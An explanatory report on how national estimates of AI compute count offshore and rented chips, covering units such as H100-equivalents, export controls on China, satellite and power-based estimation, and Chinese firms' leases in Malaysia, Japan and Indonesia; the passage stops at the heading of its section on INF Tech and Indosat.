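# Offshore data centers and rented cloud computing in estimates of a country's AI compute

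## What is a national compute estimate, and whose compute does it count?

A national compute estimate is a figure for how much computing power a country has for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and researchers use these estimates to judge what a rival could do with AI, and the comparison between the United States and China draws the most attention. They usually count the AI chips located in a country or the chips its companies own. Both methods can leave out chips that those companies rent abroad, or that a foreign partner installs there for them. Chinese AI developers use a great deal of this offshore capacity, much of it Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, so the omission matters most for estimates of China.

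Computing power, or compute, limits both the models an AI developer can train and how much it can use them. Training, the process of building a model from data, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The number of operations a developer can perform is roughly the number of its chips, times the speed of each, times the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the length of the run. A developer with few chips has to train a smaller model, use less data or wait longer. Inference, the running of a finished model for users, draws on the same chips. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference, for around a billion users, and research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. A country with an excellent model and few chips could offer that model to few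 people, or run only a few copies of it on its own problems.

Compute is also physical, unlike expertise and algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes AI chips as highly specialized products of a concentrated supply chain, and notes that a government can restrict access to them. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins observed that governments had begun to treat chips as a geostrategic resource. The United States has a further reason to want an estimate, because it has tried for four years to limit China's supply. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that without a credible number, nobody can tell how well those limits work or how large the American lead is.

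### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design others. A cluster is a group of these chips connected by a fast network so they can work on the same job. Large clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

Because the chips differ so much in speed, most researchers convert them to H100-equivalents rather than simply counting them. They take the peak number of operations per second a chip can perform on 8-bit numbers and divide it by the H100's figure, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses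 16-bit performance. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time.

US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100:

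1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800 TPP.

Multiplying by bit length makes the measure comparable across number formats, since a chip can typically perform about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. A US rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, would have capped many countries' chip imports at 790 million TPP over three years. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) translated the cap into roughly 50,000 H100s. That works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip, which matches the calculation above.

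Both units measure only peak arithmetic speed, ignoring memory, software and the speed of the links between chips. They can understate the usefulness of chips such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Its arithmetic speed is about 15 percent of an H100's, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese customers bought count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 can move data in and out of memory very quickly, which matters a great deal in inference, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model. A total in H100-equivalents is therefore a fair guide to training capacity and a rougher one to inference. The units could also overstate the capacity of Huawei's chips, which may perform below their specifications in practice.

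Some estimates are given in gigawatts of electrical power, which does not convert to computing power at a fixed rate because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, while its computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly quadrupled in each year.

### Territory, ownership and use

Once the chips are in a common unit, the estimator has to assign each one to a country. A territorial count assigns a chip to the country where it is located. An ownership count assigns it by the nationality of the company that owns it, usually defined by where that company is headquartered. A use count assigns it by the nationality of the company that runs work on it.

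Take an invented case. A data center in Malaysia holds 100,000 H100s; an American company owns them and leases all of them to a Chinese AI developer. The chips are Malaysian in a territorial count, American in an ownership count and Chinese in a use count. Small changes to the case bring the counts closer together or further apart:

| Where the 100,000 chips stand, who owns them and who uses them | Territorial count | Ownership count | Use count |
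|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia; American owner, Chinese tenant | Malaysia | United States | China |
| Malaysia; American owner runs its own models | Malaysia | United States | United States |
| Malaysia; Chinese owner runs its own models | Malaysia | China | China |
| Texas; American owner, American tenant | United States | United States | United States |

Counting the cluster leased to the Chinese developer by use instead of ownership moves 100,000 H100-equivalents from the US total to China's, which changes the gap between the two countries by 200,000. If an ownership total for the United States is compared with a use total for China, the cluster is counted twice.

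Published figures use all these methods and are easily confused. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) counts compute by territory. It identifies 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data center capacity worldwide in 2024, with 9.2 gigawatts, or 67 percent, in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts it by ownership. It estimates that five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. The two American shares are similar partly by coincidence, since they cover different years and use different units, and the ownership figure includes whatever the five companies have built abroad.

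Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and it states that its 5 percent figure for China excludes offshore capacity. The figure also leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk counts the chips inside China, including smuggled ones, plus those that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, and arrives at more than an eighth of the world's compute. Rented capacity is the least certain part of that sum. ChinaTalk's figure counts chips in China by location and chips abroad by who uses them. A count based only on use would also subtract any chips in China that foreign companies rent.

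The compute a country owns differs from the compute it uses because so much AI work runs on rented machines. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud computing lets customers use chips over the internet from anywhere in the world. The largest providers are hyperscalers, a handful of companies that build data centers on a vast scale. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out AI chips. Meta usually counts as a hyperscaler too, although it has no cloud division and uses its chips itself. According to Epoch AI, the group's share of world AI compute, including Meta's, rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Alibaba and Tencent are the main Chinese cloud providers.

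Neoclouds are newer and smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active data center capacity around the end of 2025. Others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and Epoch AI believes there are dozens more. Hyperscalers sometimes rent from neoclouds too. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from them and then rents it to its own clients, so there can be more than one contract between a chip's owner and the company whose model runs on it. Colocation companies lease out floor space, power and cooling for servers that others own.

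Counting compute by who owns the chips leaves out what a developer rents, and American developers are the clearest example. Epoch AI's median estimates are that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both owned very little of this hardware, so a table of chip owners would put two of the world's leading AI developers near zero. The error mostly cancels out in the total for the United States, because the companies they rent from are also American. But when a Chinese company rents from an American one, an ownership count credits that compute to the United States instead of China.

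Counting compute by who uses it is sometimes ambiguous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, and the chips involved could be counted as the developer's or the host's. Epoch AI believes this choice changes its estimates by around 10 to 25 percent. Ownership can also be ambiguous, since a developer may share a data center with outside investors through a joint venture.

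The mismatch extends beyond China. American companies also build abroad on a large scale. Tan puts the hyperscalers' investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and recorded the nationality of the operator, meaning the company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their total investment value, which the study used as a proxy for compute. Among projects with reported AI applications, the American share of value was 56 percent. These numbers are rough, because investment is a loose proxy and the researchers could find no operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total.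 Even so, they undermine the assumption, which Richardson and colleagues found in several earlier studies, that a country controls the data centers inside its borders. The host government has a legal claim over what happens on its territory, but the operator's home government also has one over its own companies wherever they work.

Work on "compute sovereignty" has begun to separate these layers. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory and the nationalities of the data center owners and chip vendors. It does not consider the tenants who rent the compute. That may be reasonable for a country worried about its own dependence on foreigners, but a country that wants to know how large a model its rival can train needs to know who the tenants are, and a use count comes closest to answering that question. A use count is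 also the hardest to compile, because often only the parties to a lease know its terms, whereas data centers have physical locations and chip purchases leave a trace in company accounts.

### Limits on chip sales to China, 2022 to January 2026

US export controls explain much of the Chinese demand for chips in other countries. In October 2022, the United States barred exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, according to Asia Times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had based its limits on chips' arithmetic speed and how fast they exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the barred chips but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted those too in October 2023, according to figures used by ChinaTalk.

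The 2023 revision also required exporters, from November 17 of that year, to get a license before supplying advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for a site outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement had remained in force throughout.

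Nvidia's next design for China was the H20, with a TPP of only about 2,400. Sales continued until April 2025, when the United States restricted that chip as well. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to export chips to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them, but it would now consider them case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a set memory speed. The H200, a successor to the H100 with the same arithmetic speed and faster memory, qualifies at about 15,800 TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 is about two and a half times as fast, at nearly 40,000 TPP, and does not qualify. Among other conditions, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

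This relaxation covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of refusal still applied to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia. The Chinese government asked its large technology companies to consider domestic chips first.

Renting remained legal through all of these changes. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From late 2023, a supplier needed a license to sell H100s to a Chinese company for use in Malaysia, but a cloud company that already owned H100s there could rent them to the same customer without one. Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Tan notes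 that BIS could have added remote-access conditions to its export licenses but historically did not. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that a company in China cannot import the chips, but "you can export your data to train your model" and bring the model home.

BIS moved to restrict large-scale renting only in November 2026. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments, so the legality of some past arrangements may still be disputed.

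## Why do satellite images, power data and chip sales miss rented capacity?

Researchers estimate a country's compute mainly from satellite images, electricity data, chip sales and official statistics. These sources describe buildings and hardware, such as how much heat a site can shed or how many chips a company bought, but they rarely show who uses the chips. This matters less for a national total inside China, because the tenant of a Chinese data center is usually another Chinese company. In Malaysia the tenant could be Chinese, American or local, and researchers who count compute by user need to know which before they can assign the chips to a country.

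### Satellite images

The leading open effort is Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, which started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later, Epoch AI's *Data centers* listed 99 sites, most of them still in the United States, with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also tracks data centers by satellite but sells its results to companies, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

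Epoch AI first learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or permits, then buys high-resolution images of it. The *Methodology* for its database lists three features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Images from different dates show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs.

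The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

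The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow through the towers listed in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same figure.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. Its researchers initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, so their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model cannot estimate the power of Amazon's standard data centers, each of which can house tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious external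 fans.

Researchers also have to infer whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, cites evidence including colored streaks left in an image by moving fan blades, condensed water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. By August 2026 these signs pointed to three working buildings with 170 megawatts of IT power.

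Epoch AI estimates that the database covered about 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which visualizes the same data, counted three Chinese sites among the database's 86 in September 2026 and attributed the low number to the limits of open sources. For Southeast Asia, Epoch AI names two sites in Malaysia, both run by the data center company DayOne. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss everywhere, and together they could hold a significant amount of compute.

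An older Epoch AI dataset had similar gaps. It covered 10 to 20 percent of global cluster performance as of March 2025. According to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, Epoch AI anonymizes Chinese systems and rounds their specifications. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

### From megawatts to chips

A power figure becomes a chip count in two steps. Suppose a data center can draw 100 megawatts in total. Some of that runs the cooling and other building systems, so the estimator divides by an overhead factor, the ratio of total power to IT power. With a factor of 1.25:

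100 MW ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW for computing equipment

80 MW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip = about 57,000 chips

80 MW ÷ 2 kW per chip = 40,000 newer chips

A data center needs much more power per chip than the chip's data sheet lists, because the servers' ordinary processors, memory and networking also draw power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. In the *Methodology* for its chip-ownership estimates, Epoch AI calculates the full requirement from disclosures by the neocloud CoreWeave, which added 290 megawatts of capacity and about 197,000 chips in 2024, nearly all of them H100s or the similar H200s. That comes to 1,472 watts per chip. For the newer B200, Epoch AI uses 2,080 watts.

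The site with newer chips has fewer of them but more computing power. A B200 is two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 40,000 B200s equal roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 57,000 for the older chips. The overhead factor matters less. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most other operators, which would leave 83 or 71 megawatts for equipment in this example.

Images of a building do not show which chips are inside. Unless a company has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner was buying about a quarter before the site opened. Four of its site estimates show how much this choice matters: the one for Horinger and those in *Alibaba Zhangbei*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *DayOne Nusajaya*.

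| Site | IT power | Chips Epoch AI assumes | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 190 | Alibaba |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 480 | Huawei |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 221 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 560 | ByteDance (speculative) |
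| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | Nvidia H100 and B300 | 584,000 | 1,230 | Unknown |

Zhangbei and Horinger have almost the same power, but the compute estimate for Horinger is two and a half times as high. Assuming it holds Nvidia's best chips, the Malaysian site has more than six times as much compute per megawatt as Zhangbei. If all its chips were H100s, its 473 megawatts would support only about 320,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips there, so it cannot use the owner's purchases to check which chips they are.

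### Grid connections and permits

Electricity records can confirm a satellite estimate or reveal a site before construction starts. Some grid operators announce large new connections. In the United States, data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application may list their number and capacity. Operators have often installed enough backup to cover the site's full load, although the largest AI data centers increasingly have less.

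Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147. Few sites outside the United States are as well documented, because many local governments do not publish permits. Substations in China are also harder to assess from satellite images because the equipment is often inside a rectangular building.

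These records describe how much electricity a site may draw, not how much it uses. Data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because chips sit idle or undergo maintenance. An estimate that mistook a site's monthly consumption for its capacity would therefore miss 20 to 40 percent of the chips. Estimates based on capacity can overcount AI chips if a company has reserved power for buildings it has not yet built, or has filled some of the halls with ordinary servers. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* notes that many data centers in western China still mainly do general-purpose computing and storage.

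### Chip sales and customs records

Estimators can avoid having to find data centers by starting with chip sales. To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI converts the company's reported revenue into a number of chips using estimated prices, then divides the chips among buyers using Nvidia's comments to investors, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. For China, it mostly counts the models that Nvidia designed for that market.

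The global total is fairly reliable, but the breakdown by owner is less so. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to buyers that Epoch AI does not track individually. Neoclouds, some of them in Asia, may own more than half of that share.

Even a complete list of chip buyers would not show who rents the chips. Nvidia books its revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The assembler sells the servers to a cloud company, which rents them out. The cloud company records the rent in its own accounts, usually combined with its other cloud revenue, and the rental creates no new chip sale for an analyst to count. The renter can also change from month to month while the owner stays the same.

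Oracle, for example, bought an estimated 7 to 8 percent of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025. OpenAI is its largest cloud customer, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is also a customer. Nvidia's sales to Oracle would look the same whichever company used the chips. Epoch AI separately estimates compute by user, but only for five developers, all American. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer.

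Customs records can at least show which country the chips went to. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI used these records and domestic production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. This estimate counts chips by location, so it does not show who rents them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also counts by location, put the American share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

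China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. If servers were smuggled, some chips that appear to be available for rent in Malaysia are actually in China.

According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. Even so, an estimate of offshore capacity based on purchase records would overstate what Megaspeed has available to rent by more than half, and the records would still not show who rents the chips it does have.

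### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes its own figures for national computing capacity, usually in exaflops (EFLOPS), or billions of billions of operations per second. Sinolytics reports a total of 788 EFLOPS of AI compute by June 2025, measured in 16-bit operations. An H100 performs 989 trillion of those per second, according to the chip specifications that Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, compiled. The conversion is:

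788 EFLOPS ÷ 989 trillion operations per second = about 800,000 H100s

A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a later figure of 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. Converting an official total like this into H100s requires knowing the number format. The figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speech used 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if it used 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast. In the 8-bit case, China's capacity would hardly have changed in six months.

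*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports an official national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, stated in yet another format, 32-bit operations. The target covers China's computing capacity in general, so it cannot be compared with an AI total even after converting the units.

ChinaTalk independently estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China: 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made by Chinese companies. The higher reading of the official figure is reasonably close to this total, but the agreement is weak evidence that the official figure is right, because it is published without a list of chips and it is unclear whether smuggled ones are included. The government also has an interest in how large its computing sector appears.

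As measures of capacity installed in China, the official totals would in any case exclude what Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

### The same methods at a foreign site

The building itself is often easier to study abroad than in China. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is one of the largest AI data centers in the world, ranking fifth by power in a late-November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Data centers*. Epoch AI could use satellite and drone images and the operator's statements about the campus's capacity, whereas for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in China, it relied on satellite images and its models.

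The physical estimate still involves some guesswork. In early April 2026, four of the buildings at Nusajaya looked mostly complete but still had construction work at the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months for the builders to finish and three more for the operator to reach full capacity, so it counted the buildings as operational from October 2. The four buildings account for 233 of the site's 473 megawatts and just over half of its estimated compute. New images could confirm or correct that assumption about timing.

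Satellite images cannot show who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists no user for Nusajaya, and DayOne's *Green Malaysia Data Center* describes the customers of the company's Malaysian campuses only as "hyperscalers and enterprises." Nusajaya's location doesn't identify the user either. Gonzales (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* that OpenAI has agreed to become an anchor customer at two planned data centers in Malaysia, so a large Nvidia cluster there may well serve an American developer. Identifying the tenant takes other evidence, such as leases, tender documents or financing records.

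Not knowing how much of a site Chinese tenants rent creates more uncertainty about China's compute than not knowing exactly how many chips the site has. In the worked example of a 100-megawatt site with 57,000 chips, an error of up to a factor of 1.4 in the power estimate would put the true number between about 41,000 and 80,000. A Chinese tenant using 10 percent of the site would have 5,700 chips, while one using 90 percent would have about 51,000, a ninefold difference. If the site had no Chinese tenant, it should add nothing to China's total.

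Nusajaya could add anywhere from nothing to about 584,000 H100-equivalents to China's total. The upper end exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate of 400,000 for all the Nvidia compute that customers in China bought through official channels from 2022 to 2025. Both ends are extremes, and the images and power records don't show which figure in between is more likely.

Rented capacity is hard to detect partly because tenants of a shared site leave no separate physical trace. Their servers may stand in the same hall, draw power through the same substation and release heat through the same cooling towers. A chip running a Chinese company's model looks the same from outside as one running an American company's. A cloud provider can also move a customer to other servers, or to another data center, without building anything or delivering equipment. A company that leases an entire building is slightly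 easier to study because researchers can estimate the building's capacity, but they still have to learn of the lease from another source.

It can be hard to tell who uses a data center inside China too. The Bayin Ulanqab campus in Inner Mongolia belongs to VNET, a company that hosts other firms' equipment, and Epoch AI's identification of ByteDance as the chips' owner and user is speculative. If the tenant turned out to be Alibaba, the estimates for both companies would change, but China's total would stay the same.

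## By what arrangements do Chinese firms obtain compute abroad?

In the best-known cases, Chinese companies rent the AI chips they use abroad. One company owns the building, another owns the chips, and a Chinese customer pays to run its work on them, sometimes through an intermediary. Reporters and analysts have identified most of these parties in four cases. ByteDance rents from Oracle, mainly in Johor, and from Aolani Cloud, a neocloud based in Singapore. Tencent reportedly rents from Datasection, a listed Japanese company. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, rents from the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat.

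| User | Chip owner | Building | Reported scale | Source of the user's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle | DayOne and possibly other developers, Malaysia | 600–700 MW forecast for the largest site | Analysts' estimates |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Unnamed site, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s planned (90,000 H100-equivalents) | Unnamed sources |
| Tencent | Datasection | Sites near Osaka and in Sydney | Much of 15,000 Blackwell chips (at most about 37,500 H100-equivalents) | Unnamed sources |
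| INF Tech | Indosat | Indosat's site in Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell chips (5,800 H100-equivalents) | Unnamed sources |

Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, and the conversions count each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s. Company filings and statements support many details of these deals, such as what hardware a provider bought, but the names of the Chinese users come from analysts and unnamed sources.

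### ByteDance and Oracle in Johor

ByteDance's arrangement with Oracle is probably the largest. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis estimated in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that ByteDance was Oracle's biggest customer for AI chips. They expected the two companies' largest joint cluster to reach 600 to 700 megawatts by mid-2026, and possibly 2 gigawatts by 2028. They also reported that many in the industry believe most of Oracle's AI chips in Southeast Asia serve ByteDance. Oracle, however, presented its planned Malaysian cloud region as a service for customers and partners in Malaysia, who could order clusters of up to 131,072 Blackwell chips.

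A developer such as DayOne finds the land and power and puts up the building. Oracle leases space in it, then buys and installs the servers. ByteDance rents the chips from Oracle and uses them over a network.

Data center developers want commitments of ten years or more before they build at this scale, because they need seven to nine years to recover their costs. Neoclouds often rent out chips for only two or three years, with five at the upper end. Tan reports that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. A cloud company like Oracle could therefore still be paying for a building after its Chinese customer has left, and a customer from another country could take over the chips.

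DayOne's disclosures indicate that ByteDance also leases a great deal of space without Oracle. DayOne filed for a US stock market listing on October 5, 2026 (The Star, *DayOne Data Centers files for US IPO*, 2026). Its prospectus attributed 69.2 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 to one technology company with a leading short-video platform (reported in Zheng, *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*, 2026). DayOne did not name this customer, but the news site The Information identified it as ByteDance. Oracle was second, with about 15 percent of revenue (Yang, *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, 2026).

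At the end of June 2026, DayOne was billing customers for 666 megawatts. If revenue is roughly proportional to power, the two shares convert to:

69.2% × 666 MW = about 460 MW leased by ByteDance

15% × 666 MW = about 100 MW leased by Oracle

The conversion is crude because prices differ between sites and capacity grew during the half-year. It suggests that a joint cluster of 600 to 700 megawatts would have taken up nearly all of DayOne's billed capacity worldwide, so either the cluster includes other developers' buildings or it grew more slowly than the analysts expected.

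It is less clear who owns the computers in the space that ByteDance leases directly. DayOne provides the halls, power and cooling, and its customers bring their own servers. As a Chinese company, ByteDance could not have acquired advanced Nvidia chips for these halls after November 2023 unless its supplier had a US license. The halls could contain a cloud company's chips, older or slower chips, or ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis observed that ByteDance signs contracts with local AI cloud providers whenever it expands into a new area, which would fit with a cloud company owning the chips. Yang reports that by September 2026 ByteDance had booked 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and e-commerce businesses. Some of that capacity may run AI models, but an estimate of ByteDance's AI compute should not include all of it.

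Based on the prospectus, ByteDance is a plausible user of DayOne's Nusajaya campus, where Epoch AI could not identify the chip owner. But the revenue share covers sites in several countries and does not show which ones ByteDance uses. Even the sole tenant of a data center may not be the one using its chips. Unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) expected Oracle to be the only tenant at DayOne sites on Batam, Indonesia, with room for at least 120 megawatts. Oracle could rent the chips there to ByteDance, an American developer or many smaller customers.

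### ByteDance and Aolani in Malaysia

Aolani is a much smaller company than Oracle, and its known business depends heavily on ByteDance. It has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a far larger plan that the Wall Street Journal later reported. Aolani would own and operate 500 server racks with 72 Blackwell chips each, or 36,000 chips, at a cost of about $2.5 billion. Aivres, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, would supply the racks. ByteDance would use the cluster for research and development.

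These details came from people familiar with the arrangements. Aolani's registry documents show that it started in late 2023 and has a holding company in the Cayman Islands. A spokesperson said Aolani operated about $100 million of hardware, so the planned cluster would cost 25 times as much as its existing hardware. Initial payments had reportedly gone through, but it was not completely clear who was funding the cluster.

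In November 2026, Aolani was inviting banks to join a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data center, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026). Unnamed sources said the chips were for ByteDance. After the United States announced its new licensing rule that month, bankers at five lenders discussed withdrawing or declining to join. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to complete the project in compliance with the rule.

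The loan would cover less than a fifth of the $2.5 billion, and it may have been for part of the same cluster or for a different one. It is therefore better to treat the 36,000 chips as planned capacity than as installed capacity. Including all of them in an estimate of the compute ByteDance uses today could make the estimate too high by as much as 90,000 H100-equivalents.

Other data centers with Chinese customers have similarly international financing. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) reports that lending to data centers in Southeast Asia grew from almost nothing to $49 billion in two years. The stalled loans linked to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent include $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, and $372 million for Digital Halo, backed by Partners Group. A Chinese developer's compute can therefore depend on an American-owned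 building and on loans from banks in several countries. By December, some lenders wanted borrowers to show a US export license before drawing money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

### Tencent and Datasection in Japan

Datasection sold data analysis and marketing services before it moved into AI computing. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for a significant portion of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. According to a passage that Wccftech quotes, people familiar with the matter said the customer was Tencent and that it dealt with Datasection through a third party.

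Datasection's published results confirm much of this structure, but not that Tencent is the customer. In the year to March 2026, Datasection earned ¥30.5 billion of its ¥33.6 billion revenue through NauNau Japan, a Tokyo intermediary, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Its list of major customers therefore shows another Japanese company. Datasection describes the customer behind NauNau as one of the world's largest cloud providers and says confidentiality prevents it from naming the company. When Barron's asked about Tencent, chief executive Norihiko Ishihara replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

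Tan describes all 15,000 chips as B200s, but Datasection's announced purchases suggest a mixture. Digitimes reports that the company bought 5,000 B200s from the Taiwanese manufacturer Giga Computing and planned a cluster of 10,000 newer B300s in Sydney. According to Benzinga (2025), the B200s that Tencent reportedly uses are in a data center near Osaka. The Sydney cluster was to occupy a building owned by DigiCo, a property trust, and to start operating in phases from July 2026. Tencent therefore probably could not yet use all 15,000 chips when the deal became public.

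By May 2026, Datasection counted 20,180 chips under its management software across Japan, Australia and Thailand, although the Sydney site had not yet opened. It expected the existing customer relationship to bring in another ¥79.9 billion, or about $515 million, in the year to March 2027. This revenue forecast does not show how many of the chips Tencent uses, so the evidence does not support counting all of them as Chinese compute.

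### INF Tech and Indosat in Jakarta

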